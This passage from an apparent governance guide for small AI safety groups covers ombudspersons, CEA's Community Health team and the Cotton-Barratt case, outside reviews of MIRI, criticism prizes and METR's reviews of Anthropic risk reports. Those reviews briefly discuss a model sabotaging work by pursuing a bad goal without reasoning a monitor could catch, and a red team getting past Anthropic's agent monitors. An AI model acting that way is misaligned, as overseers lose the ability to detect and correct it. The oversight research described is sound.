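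Donations could replace part of the levy if no donor gave too much. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, caps each donor's share of its operating budget at 20%. Under the same rule, the scheme would need at least five donors, and any one of them could leave without closing it. Ordinary members of the movement are unlikely to cover the cost. In early 2023, a newcomer who wanted them to help pay for work on governance reform offered about $350. Nearly 430 people would have to give that much to run the scheme for a year.

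A grantmaker could help more by making membership a condition of its grants. A group couldn't escape a bad report by leaving, and the levy would be paid every year. The grantmaker could still threaten to drop the condition, but it would have to tell all 20 groups and explain why it no longer wanted them checked.

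## The Community Health team: an ombudsperson inside the community it serves

An examiner who tests 40 payments may find an odd invoice but probably won't learn that a senior researcher keeps asking out job applicants unless one of the applicants tells somebody. In a small field, the person they tell may well be the researcher's friend. An ombudsperson is meant to be a safer person to tell. The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has done similar work for years, but from inside the movement it serves. In 2021 it received a complaint about a trustee of the charity that employed the team's staff.

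### What an ombudsperson does and doesn't do

The International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, bases its standards on the four principles of independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality (*Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice*, 2022).

Under the International Ombudsman Association's code of ethics, an ombudsperson is independent in "structure, function, and appearance." Under an older version of its standards, she should also hold no other post that might compromise her independence, and she alone decides whether and how to act on a concern. Senior management should approve a written charter that sets this out.

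Impartiality means the ombudsperson doesn't take sides, even when she believes someone. Informality means she listens, explains the options, passes on messages and sometimes mediates, but doesn't rule on who was right. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, confidentiality means keeping no permanent records about visitors and sharing nothing outside the office without their permission, unless there is an imminent threat of serious harm.

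| | Ombudsperson | Human resources | Formal investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | No side in the dispute | Management | Whoever commissions the work |
| Keeps case records | Not permanently | Yes | Yes |
| Decides what happened | No | Often | Yes |
| Can discipline anyone | No | Yes, with managers | No, but can support discipline |

Telling an ombudsperson about harassment usually doesn't count as telling the organisation. This matters because an employer that knows about harassment may be legally required to act on it. The University of California's ombuds offices, under their declaration of best practices, have no authority to receive notice for the university, conduct formal investigations, act as advocates or adjudicate. A researcher who wants her supervisor disciplined therefore has to complain to someone else as well, though an ombudsperson can help her decide whom to approach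 and what to say.

A formal investigation takes much more work. The BCI, a professional body for people who plan for business disruptions, hired a law firm to examine claims a critic had published on LinkedIn. According to BCI's *External Review*, the lawyers interviewed 12 people and spent about 290 hours. At $500 an hour, that would cost $145,000, or nearly 6% of the example organisation's annual budget. Many workplace complaints need only a private conversation and an apology, and an ombudsperson can arrange both in an afternoon.

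Her promise of confidentiality may not hold in an American court, because judges have not consistently protected conversations with ombudspersons. The International Ombuds Association reported that the American Bar Association voted unanimously in February 2026 to urge states to pass a model law on ombuds practice. A group should still ask its lawyer what the ombudsperson might have to disclose in its own state or country.

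### Who the Community Health team is

In November 2026 the team had five members, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team*. Julia Wise, a former social worker, leads it. She and three colleagues take reports of problems from members of the movement. One of those colleagues, Jonathan Mannhart, previously built the system for handling such problems at ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps. The fifth member coordinates projects and analyses the team's work.

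According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team listens to people who have had a bad experience, talks to those who caused it, and advises organisations on culture and on risky projects. It isn't CEA's human resources (HR) department, but it has given some smaller EA organisations HR help. An AI safety group with no HR staff might therefore contact it about a dispute between two employees.

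The team's main sanction is keeping people out of events run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), including the EA Global conferences. It can't dismiss another organisation's employees. An older version of CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* said the team sometimes told other groups and organisations about a problem. That can damage a person's career more than missing a conference.

CEA's descriptions of the team don't include its caseload or budget. Wise (2022) said in *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* that the team spent most of its time on other kinds of work. Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie reported that CEA ended 2025 with 66 core staff and spent $21.8 million on operations that year. If spending were divided evenly among staff, the team's five people would account for about $1.65 million. The real figure is probably lower, because CEA's costs include conferences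 and an office building. Publishing the number of cases each year, sorted into a few broad types, would take CEA very little effort and help outsiders judge whether five people are enough.

### How it compares with the four standards

The team doesn't claim to be an ombuds office, and it lists such offices among the other places people might seek help. It falls furthest short on independence. CEA employs its members, and CEA's chief executive can dismiss them. Ben West, who was temporarily running CEA in early 2023, said so in a discussion with Messinger, then the team's interim head. Complaints about the team go to Wise, her manager or the chief executive, Zach Robinson, who used to be chief of staff at CEA's main funder. One of the people who take reports also advises EA Funds, the grantmaker that CEA absorbed in 2025. Even if she keeps the roles separate, a grant applicant could hesitate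 to confide in her.

The team now has sensible impartiality rules for personal ties. A member tries to hand over a case that involves a close friend, a housemate, a current or past partner, or someone who has funded her personally. Institutional conflicts are harder to deal with. They arise when a complaint is about someone above the team in its chain of reporting, a leader of Effective Ventures (EV), or anyone who controls a major funder's money for the team. In these cases, the team discusses alternatives with CEA's leadership or legal team, and might hire someone outside to give a second opinion. The team could therefore end up asking CEA's leadership how to handle a complaint about that same leadership. Signing a contract with an outsider in advance would remove the need for that conversation.

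The team is more formal than an ordinary ombudsperson because it can punish people. It can ban a man from the next conference so that the woman he harassed doesn't have to meet him, which an ordinary ombudsperson couldn't do. But a person facing a ban reasonably wants to know the accusation, answer it and appeal, and the team has to allow some of this while protecting the woman's identity. In the discussion of *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, which concerned a small EA organisation, a member of the team agreed with critics that the team's role wasn't always clear.

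The team also makes more exceptions to confidentiality. Besides physical danger, these exceptions commonly include possible crimes, matters involving someone with a role at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and incidents in places CEA is responsible for. CEA gives the invented case of Dave, who admits to stealing from a housemate. The team would describe the case to lawyers in general terms without identifying anyone. In another invented case, Ben admits to putting false information in a grant application. The team would only talk to him about it, unless a second person reported the same thing. An older edition of CEA's *Contact people for the EA community* disclosed two mistakes Wise had made over confidentiality. By the time Wise, Low and Darnell updated it in 2024, the team had a new written policy, which they suggested reading before sharing anything sensitive.

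### The complaint about a trustee

In February 2023 TIME published an article on women's experiences in effective altruism. One woman said that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She was surprised to find she would be staying in his home, and said that he made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had been a trustee of EV UK since 2020. The incident had happened more than five years before the article appeared. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation* that Cotton-Barratt's account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he accepted he had made significant mistakes.

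The woman had gone to Wise in 2021. Wise said she was friends with Cotton-Barratt, and the two women went ahead because neither could think of a better option. The woman thought it was unhealthy for the movement that people with power were so closely connected. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologised. The woman later wrote that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

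By the standards of informal dispute resolution, this was a decent result for the person who complained, but it did much less for anyone Cotton-Barratt might meet afterwards. Wise learned of a couple of other questionable situations, in some cases from him. None seemed as serious to her on its own, but she later said she should have paid more attention to the pattern. A few months before the article, he told her he had made another woman uncomfortable more recently. Wise didn't contact that woman, and later considered that a mistake too.

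The people Wise had told about some of her concerns included two EV trustees. Nicole Ross was her manager and sat on the American board. Toby Ord sat on the British board at the time, but Wise approached him as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute. The full boards first heard of the concerns on 3 February 2023, when Wise told them after reading TIME's article. Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February. Wise said she hoped she would have gone to the board without the article, but that she might not have.

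### What the investigation found

The two EV boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the team's response. Effective Ventures published the boards' conclusions in January 2024, nearly a year after Cotton-Barratt resigned. The boards unanimously found that he had on several occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. Some of these incidents happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards also found that in at least one case he kept making unwanted attempts at contact after being asked to stop. He said this finding confused him, but he accepted that the overall impression was broadly accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions.

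The boards called his conduct sexual misconduct and banned him from EV's activities for two years from his resignation. He had to complete training before returning, and after that he would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events.

They also found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response, but the team had no formal way to hand over a friend's case and no policy on when to tell the boards. Ross had only partial information, so almost nobody could check Wise's decisions. The team had also done too little to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards considered dismissing or suspending members of the team but decided that neither the impact of the mistakes nor the intent behind them justified it. They ordered written policies on conflicts of interest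 and escalation, which EV's lawyers had to approve.

EV chose and paid the investigators, as it had with Mintz, and only the boards and legal teams saw the full report. The published findings still embarrassed EV, which is some evidence that the process worked. Ross stayed out of the boards' deliberations. One weakness was that Wise already knew about the women the lawyers interviewed, so the investigation could show how the team had handled the reports it received, but not how many women had decided not to report.

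A conventional ombudsperson might have done better than Wise in 2021, because she wouldn't have been a friend of the accused or worked for a charity that he helped to govern. But the ombudsperson couldn't have told the boards without the woman's permission either, and she would have had no power to remove him. The woman also needed a formal way to reach someone who could act, and a person with no stake in the outcome to explain what would happen if she used it. Wise now wishes she had asked the women for permission to consult a colleague or hand over the case.

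### What the team changed

The team spent dozens of hours on its own review and consulted seven professionals in HR, law, consulting and ombuds work. More than one person now looks at most cases, particularly when the accused has power in the movement. The team is quicker to seek out other people who may have relevant information and to pass a case to a colleague when a member has a personal tie. It planned a system to flag when different staff members receive complaints about the same person, and reminders to return to old cases.

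These changes directly address what went wrong. The second reader is probably the most valuable, since a colleague with no friendship at stake might have asked in 2021 why the board didn't know. But that colleague would also have worked for CEA. When the team described the changes, it was still looking for a way to handle institutional conflicts, and thought a suitable outsider might not always be willing to help.

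EV's sanctions apply to fewer projects than they did in 2024. The boards warned at the time that their decisions would bind projects only while they belonged to EV, and nearly all have since left. Each new charity now has to decide for itself whom to exclude, without access to the full report.

### Can insiders handle complaints about leaders and funders?

Most of the public discussion was about Wise's friendship with Cotton-Barratt. One reader pointed out that his seat on EV UK's board was another key potential conflict, because EV UK was the legal home of the team's employer. The reader thought this conflict was probably weaker in practice, since EV UK seemed to have had little influence over its projects before November 2022. The reader also suggested a standing rule that someone outside those lines of authority handle any complaint about CEA's leaders, EV's boards or senior staff at a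 funder supplying more than about 10% of the money. The team's current policy recognises nearly all the same conflicts but doesn't guarantee that an outsider will handle such complaints.

The 2023 reform project, for which Wise did most of the work, drew a related objection. In the comments on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), one reader asked how a project led by a member of the Community Health team could fairly consider abolishing that team. She also worried that whatever had caused the team to mishandle misconduct could narrow the list of reforms. Wise agreed that she was the wrong person to evaluate her own team and said that separate investigations were doing that. Her project would look at practical matters, such as why some small organisations had no written policy on harassment. Ozzie Gooen, who helped run the project, said he was volunteering about five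 hours a week and that no senior figures in the movement had set it up or were overseeing it.

That answers the suspicion that CEA's leaders were steering the project, but it only partly answers the reader's point. The lawyers were investigating one case, so nobody outside had the job of asking whether the movement should have a different kind of team. Wise said she didn't want her project to discourage others, but people tend to leave a subject alone once someone respected is working on it.

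When readers asked for contact people outside CEA, Messinger replied that the team had long wanted more contact people and was open to some versions of the idea. But the work involves sensitive tradeoffs, so the team would need to trust someone a great deal before vouching for them, and it couldn't train or observe a person who worked separately. Two separate services might also each receive one complaint about the same person and miss the pattern. If the team found an outsider with the right skills and free time, it would want to hire them.

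The worry about patterns is serious, especially with a strict ombudsperson who keeps no permanent records. But in this case one insider did know about several incidents, and that wasn't enough. The argument about trust is weaker. It explains why CEA might not want to recommend a stranger, but a woman with a complaint about a CEA leader may trust a stranger more. Messinger did offer three volunteers who could listen to people and pass on feedback. However, one worked for another EV project and another was paid through a CEA grant, so two of the three had ties to CEA.

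An outside ombudsperson would need to learn how people in AI safety live and work. She might not realise at first that someone's housemate could also be a grantmaker. But a few conversations could teach her this, and HR staff in film, medicine and universities deal with similar overlaps between work and social life.

### Evidence from universities and research agencies

Many universities have ombuds offices, as does the US National Institutes of Health, but there is little good evidence on how well they work. Offices commonly report how many people visited, what kinds of concern they brought and whether they were satisfied. These figures don't show what would have happened without the office. If visits double, staff may trust the ombudsperson more, or their managers may be behaving worse. Satisfaction surveys also miss employees who stayed away because they thought the ombudsperson was too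 close to management.

The profession's standards make research difficult. An office that destroys its notes can't give them to a researcher later, and former visitors may not want anyone to contact them. The International Ombuds Association's *Resources for Practicing Ombuds* describes an effectiveness project that collects offices' reports, brochures and surveys to build a toolkit. This could help offices explain their work, but it doesn't measure results. Nobody seems to have run a trial like the Gujarat one for ombudspersons, assigning them at random to some workplaces and not others.

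A group can't assume that the fraud figures showing smaller losses at organisations with hotlines also apply to an ombudsperson. Someone has to follow up a hotline report, whereas an ombudsperson may do nothing further if the visitor asks her not to. An ombuds office can do harm if an employee thinks she has made a complaint when she has only had a confidential chat. The case for an ombudsperson rests mostly on common sense, because she costs little and people say things in private that they wouldn't put in a formal complaint. A group that hires one should tell staff plainly what she can't do.

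### Three arrangements for the example organisation

The example organisation could give the job to one of its outside directors, hire an ombudsperson on contract, or share one with other groups. The prices below are based on two concerns a year among its 12 staff, which is probably high. The hourly rates are $125 for staff and directors, as before, $500 for a lawyer, and an assumed $250 for an experienced ombudsperson.

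| Arrangement | Hours a year | First year | Later years | Who should be able to dismiss her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named outside director | 22 | $5,250 | $2,750 | The board, with the other outside director's consent |
| Contracted ombudsperson | 32 | $13,000 | $8,000 | The two outside directors together |
| Ombudsperson shared by 20 groups | 400 across all groups | $10,400 | $8,750 | An independent committee |

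#### A named director

The director would keep an hour free each month and spend about five hours on each concern. The first year also includes 12 hours for training and writing a procedure, and a short legal review. She can demand documents and put a matter on the board's agenda, which neither kind of ombudsperson can do.

But she can't promise the same secrecy. She owes duties to the organisation, so if she learns that the chief executive is harassing someone, she may have to act even if the victim asks her not to. She will also have to vote on the chief executive's pay and work with him for years. She is the person for staff to approach when they want the board to know something.

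#### A contracted ombudsperson

An outsider would need more time for each concern, perhaps eight hours, because she would have to learn who everyone was. Her 32 hours also include four visits a year and a short summary for the board. Finding her and agreeing on a charter and contract adds $5,000 in the first year.

By default, the chief executive would sign that contract and could decline to renew it. The charter should give this power to the two outside directors, guarantee a two-year term and let them end it early only for reasons such as a breach of confidence. The ombudsperson should do no other paid work for the organisation, because her fee is too small to matter much to her, but the hope of earning $30,000 from management coaching might.

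Her summaries will be hard to anonymise in a group of 12. If she tells the board that one junior researcher has a problem with one senior researcher, everybody will guess their names. She may have to say only that the board should review how the organisation assigns credit for papers.

#### A shared ombudsperson

The 20 groups in the pooled audit scheme would have about 144 staff if they spent as much per person as the example organisation. At the same rate of complaints, a shared ombudsperson would hear 24 concerns a year. She would spend 192 hours on these, 120 on visits and 40 on summaries for the member groups. Another 48 hours would cover training, a joint report and a deputy for cases in which she had a conflict of interest. Including $5,000 for administration, the service would cost $105,000 a year, or 0.35% of the groups' combined budgets.

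Sharing an ombudsperson would cost the example organisation less than hiring its own contractor in the first year and slightly more in later years. Tiny groups would save much more. One with a $300,000 budget would pay $1,050 a year. The larger groups would be paying for independence and anonymity, since no single chief executive could end the ombudsperson's contract, and a summary covering 144 people would be much harder to trace to any one of them.

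A shared ombudsperson is also the only one of the three with much chance of raising a complaint about a grantmaker safely. If she passes on one employee's complaint that a programme officer hinted at money in return for a date, the grantmaker can probably work out which group the employee works for. If people at four groups describe similar behaviour and she gets each person's permission to pass this on, she can do so without naming a group. However, she would have to remember the earlier conversations without keeping a file on the programme officer. A compromise would be to let visitors leave a sealed note, which she would open only if someone else complained about the same person.

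The committee that hires the pooled auditors could appoint the ombudsperson, but she and the auditors shouldn't share information about individuals. The committee should keep the members' chief executives and the main grantmaker out of the decision on whether to renew her contract.

The Community Health team already offers a free version of this service, and the example organisation could add the team's contact details to its staff handbook immediately. The team's knowledge of the field may well make it the better choice for a dispute between two of the organisation's researchers. The handbook also needs a second contact for complaints about CEA or the organisation's main grantmaker.

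None of the three arrangements includes the cost of a formal investigation. As with a dismissal, the board should decide in advance who can approve that spending when the complaint is about the chief executive. It should also make sure that staff find out if their ombudsperson leaves. Her contract could let her send all staff one short message when she goes, saying whether she wanted to leave.

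## Paying outsiders to test the strategy: reviews, red teams and prizes

A group can keep accurate accounts, treat its staff well and declare every conflict of interest while following a plan that achieves nothing or does harm. A researcher might tell an ombudsperson that her manager takes credit for her papers, but she is less likely to complain that the papers are pointless, because people who think the group's work is pointless seldom apply to work there.

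Suppose the example organisation publishes a test of how well AI models can do AI research, hoping to warn governments about rapid progress. Within a year, every major AI company is using the test to find out which changes make its models better researchers. The staff celebrate how widely the test is used, even though it is speeding up the progress that worried them. An accountant would confirm that the organisation had spent its grant as promised, and a conduct investigator would find no misconduct, so someone also has to judge whether the warning is worth the help to the companies.

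A strategy review is the only check that examines the beliefs people use to excuse misconduct. The manager who weighed 8,000 expected lives against a misleading grant report had estimated the odds herself. If outsiders reviewed her reasoning and put the odds a thousand times lower, the expected number of lives would fall to eight. She shouldn't mislead the grantmaker in either case, but the excuse would be harder to believe. The outsiders might instead decide that her project is excellent, which would make the excuse more tempting. A group therefore needs some rules that hold whatever the reviewers think of the plan.

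### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to the research nonprofit MIRI. Most of MIRI's research was on "Agent Foundations", a mathematical agenda on how an ideal reasoner should work, including how it should handle uncertainty about calculations it hasn't had time to finish. Few people outside MIRI knew enough to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review.

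MIRI submitted five recent results it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up four of the papers, with two advisers reading each. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisers then met Open Philanthropy's staff for a day to compare impressions.

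The outside reviewers judged the arguments, which they could do without an opinion about human extinction, as well as the novelty and difficulty of the results and their importance to the subject. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whether or not they liked that agenda, and separately whether more such results would reduce the risk from AI.

Both groups mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although the reviewer of one paper thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised might produce all five results in about one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's models. Christiano, who had thought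 about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It said it might be wrong about the research, and it valued MIRI's early work in explaining why AI might be dangerous. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review, and other funders could do the same.

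#### How MIRI replied

Open Philanthropy published anonymised reviews of three MIRI papers, and MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, answered them in 24 numbered points in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). He accepted much of the criticism, including nearly all of one of the harsher reviews.

His reply is more useful because he had predicted the reviews at Open Philanthropy's request. For one paper, he gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 60% "meh" and 20% bad. For another, he wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. A reviewer then reported several problems in the proof and said he couldn't confirm that it worked. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

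Soares also attributed most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a solid theory of how it reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. Nobody could settle either point by checking proofs. AI has since advanced mostly through deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected MIRI's agenda to be least useful.

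The review changed the size of the grant but had much less visible effect on MIRI's plans. Soares defended the agenda and didn't promise to drop any of it. MIRI had announced a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, before the reviews were finished.

#### One favourable reviewer

The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one machine learning expert had warmly praised MIRI's "logical induction" result. Others in the field regarded this expert as outstanding, and the expert took an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy admitted that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. *Could we re-open this discussion in view of MIRI’s achievements over the course of a year?* objected that the grant was more than seven times the size of the first but had a far shorter explanation, which rested on one anonymous expert.

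Open Philanthropy's decision was defensible, because a funder hoping for a small chance of a great success may learn more from one expert's enthusiasm than from the average score. But the more reviewers a funder asks, the more likely it is to find one who loves a mediocre agenda. If ten competent reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of loving it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A funder can guard against this by deciding beforehand what it will do if reviewers disagree, and by publishing the favourable reviews as fully as the others.

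### Prizes for criticism

A group can also offer money to anyone who finds a mistake. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have both tried this on a scale a small group couldn't afford.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, Change Our Mind | 49 | $99,500, plus $20,000 for an earlier critique |
| Open Philanthropy, Cause Exploration Prizes | Over 150 | $80,000, plus $200 for each other good-faith entry |
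| Open Philanthropy, AI Worldviews | 135 | $225,000, plus $75,000 for work outside the contest |

GiveWell ran a contest for critiques of its estimates of how much good charities do per dollar. One of its researchers read every entry, logged 100 separate suggestions and noted whether each deserved more work. GiveWell expected one of the two winning entries to change its estimate for a water chlorination programme by very roughly 5% to 10%. It thought the contest might move some money between programmes but probably wouldn't add or remove any recommended charity.

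The critique with the largest stated effect arrived before the contest opened. Three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell was wrong to assume that the benefits of deworming children stay constant over their lives. GiveWell expected to cut its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, a change it thought would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. GiveWell later paid the researchers $20,000. A group that wants criticism should probably reward people who have already offered it before advertising for more.

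Some entrants also suggested changes that GiveWell had already made, because they couldn't find the relevant calculations in its spreadsheets. Those entries were wrong, but they showed GiveWell which parts of its work outsiders couldn't follow.

In *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Smith described an Open Philanthropy contest to find new areas to fund, so entrants had little reason to criticize the areas it already funded. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest tested its beliefs more directly. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2043 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it.

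In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning entries and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The winners included an argument that financial markets aren't pricing in near-term AGI and another that AI models are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Schukraft later told a reader that the entries hadn't changed the judges' views much overall.

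The extra $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament whose results Schukraft considered the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

The announcement named no grant that would change. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk grew greatly over the next three years, so the sceptics didn't persuade it to retreat. That could mean that they were wrong, or that a funder that judges criticism of its own worldview is hard to persuade. A contest would be a better test if the organiser said in advance what it would change if it lost the argument, and let an outsider award at least one prize.

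The example organisation shouldn't expect 49 entries. People write essays for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy partly because those organisations are famous and move a lot of money. A group of 12 might get three, and two of those might come from friends. It would do better to offer $2,000 to one person who has already said publicly that its plan is mistaken.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In MIRI's case, the funder commissioned the reviews, summarised them and decided what they meant. METR writes and publishes its own reviews of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR takes no payment for these reviews, in line with its rules on money from companies.

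Anthropic's first report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument. Anthropic had relied on evidence that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to catch.

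An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had already fixed some of the problems. A review can therefore lead to fixes that readers never see. Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR but didn't endorse every concern, and it published its report without waiting to resolve the remaining disagreements. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it, which any reviewer of a small group could ask too.

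#### The survey of 16 staff

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

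METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have looked as reassuring as 16 who thought it was zero.
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied less risk.
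- A heading in the survey described the abilities in question as ones that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

One of the five participants never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic's report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

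METR also found a gap in the reasoning. A model that can't completely replace researchers might still run all their experiments while people choose the direction, and this could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer asked only to approve or reject the report would have approved it, and Anthropic could then have used the same weak survey for a more capable model.

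#### Who controlled the text

METR started work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Their agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information, though METR could disclose any removals. Anthropic could also block the whole review while the process was a pilot. It used neither power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

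Anthropic had let METR tell people about the review while it was under way, so a veto would have been obvious. That gave METR some of the protection its contract lacked. Anthropic has also kept inviting reviews, and METR published two more in October and November 2026, on separate sections of the company's August report.

METR has gone further with some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems by using a red team, people who try to make something fail. In March 2026 one METR employee reported finding several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents after spending three weeks trying to get past them. A small group can have a plan tested in the same way. An outsider could spend two days playing an AI company that tries to profit from the example organisation's new test, and might well find the problem before publication.

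### Critics who mean it

The cheapest alternative to an outside reviewer is a colleague playing devil's advocate. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on the technique. In a typical experiment, people made a business decision after reading an expert's recommendation. Some also read a critique of it, while others read a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Across the studies, people who read a critique did better than those who had only the recommendation. The evidence that rival plans helped was weaker.

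In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether it matters if a critic is sincere. They had small groups discuss a problem with one member who disagreed with the rest. In some groups, that member sincerely held the minority view. In others, she openly played devil's advocate, and the rest either didn't know her real opinion, knew she believed what she was saying, or knew she didn't. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three devil's advocates, including the one who believed her own arguments. A related experiment by Nemeth and other colleagues that year suggested that a devil's advocate can lead people to think up new support for their original view.

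People usually look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), a study of 201 managers and employees, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey also found that real disagreement within a group reduced this habit more than a devil's advocate did.

A critic can be useful even when wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision with four candidates. They divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite almost never found the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different favourites did better, even when every favourite was wrong, and did better still when one member had favoured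 the best candidate from the start.

These experiments involved short discussions with little at stake, and the hiring task had a correct answer that the researchers knew, unlike a strategy for preventing a catastrophe. The studies are better evidence for the ranking (a sincere critic, then an assigned one, then none) than for how much a real organisation would gain. Using an assigned critic still takes only an afternoon and is worth doing between reviews.

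### Reviewers who share the worldview, and reviewers who don't

A reviewer who shares the staff's expectation of transformative AI within three years may mark down a slow project without asking whether the deadline is right. But staff will stop reading a review that dismisses the whole danger as science fiction on its first page.

More discussion may not resolve disagreements between reviewers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at about 0.4%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates. An organization that chooses all its reviewers from one side can therefore largely determine the verdict.

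Reviewers who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree on many points about a strategy. A sceptic can judge whether the plan would work if AI were as dangerous as the organisation believes, much as Open Philanthropy's advisers judged MIRI's progress separately from the value of its agenda. If both a believer and a sceptic think that no government will read the organisation's reports, the staff can't attribute that finding to either reviewer's worldview.

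A group can most easily dismiss its critics after reading what they wrote. MIRI had warned that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may well have been true, but a group that believes this can discount any bad review. Open Philanthropy dealt with this well by asking MIRI before the review which results it would consider informative and whether another method would be better. A group that rejects every possible reviewer should have to name some other evidence that could show it is wrong.

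### A procedure for the example organisation

The organisation could run a review every two years in these steps:

1. The outside directors and the chief executive agree on the questions before anyone suggests a reviewer. They might ask which step of the plan is most likely to fail, who could use the work to do harm, and what evidence should make the organisation stop.
2. The outside directors choose three reviewers: one who shares the organisation's view of the danger but has no ties to its staff, one technical expert who thinks the danger is much smaller, and one who has studied similar plans in another field. None should depend on the organisation's main grantmaker.
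3. The chief executive confirms in writing that each reviewer is competent. Staff predict the findings and say which ones would change the plan.
4. The organisation announces the review and the reviewers' names.
5. Each reviewer writes separately before they meet, giving probabilities as percentages. One of them then writes a joint report that records their disagreements.
6. The report goes to the whole board. The reviewers publish a summary, from which the organisation can remove only confidential or dangerous details.
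7. Within 60 days the board replies to every point. It accepts the point, rejects it with reasons, or names a test and a date.
8. Six months later the outside directors publish a page on what the organisation has done.

The board should be free to reject the reviewers' advice, since three people who spend a week on a plan can easily be wrong about it. But if the board rejects the advice, it should have to do so openly and by a set date.

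#### Actions that need outside consent

A two-yearly review can't help with a decision that the chief executive wants to make tonight. For those, the organisation should keep a short list of things it won't do unless both outside directors agree in writing:

- keep something important from a funder or the public because disclosure would hurt the mission;
- publish a tool, dataset or method that a reviewer has called dangerous;
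- sign a contract that lets a company or funder block a finding;
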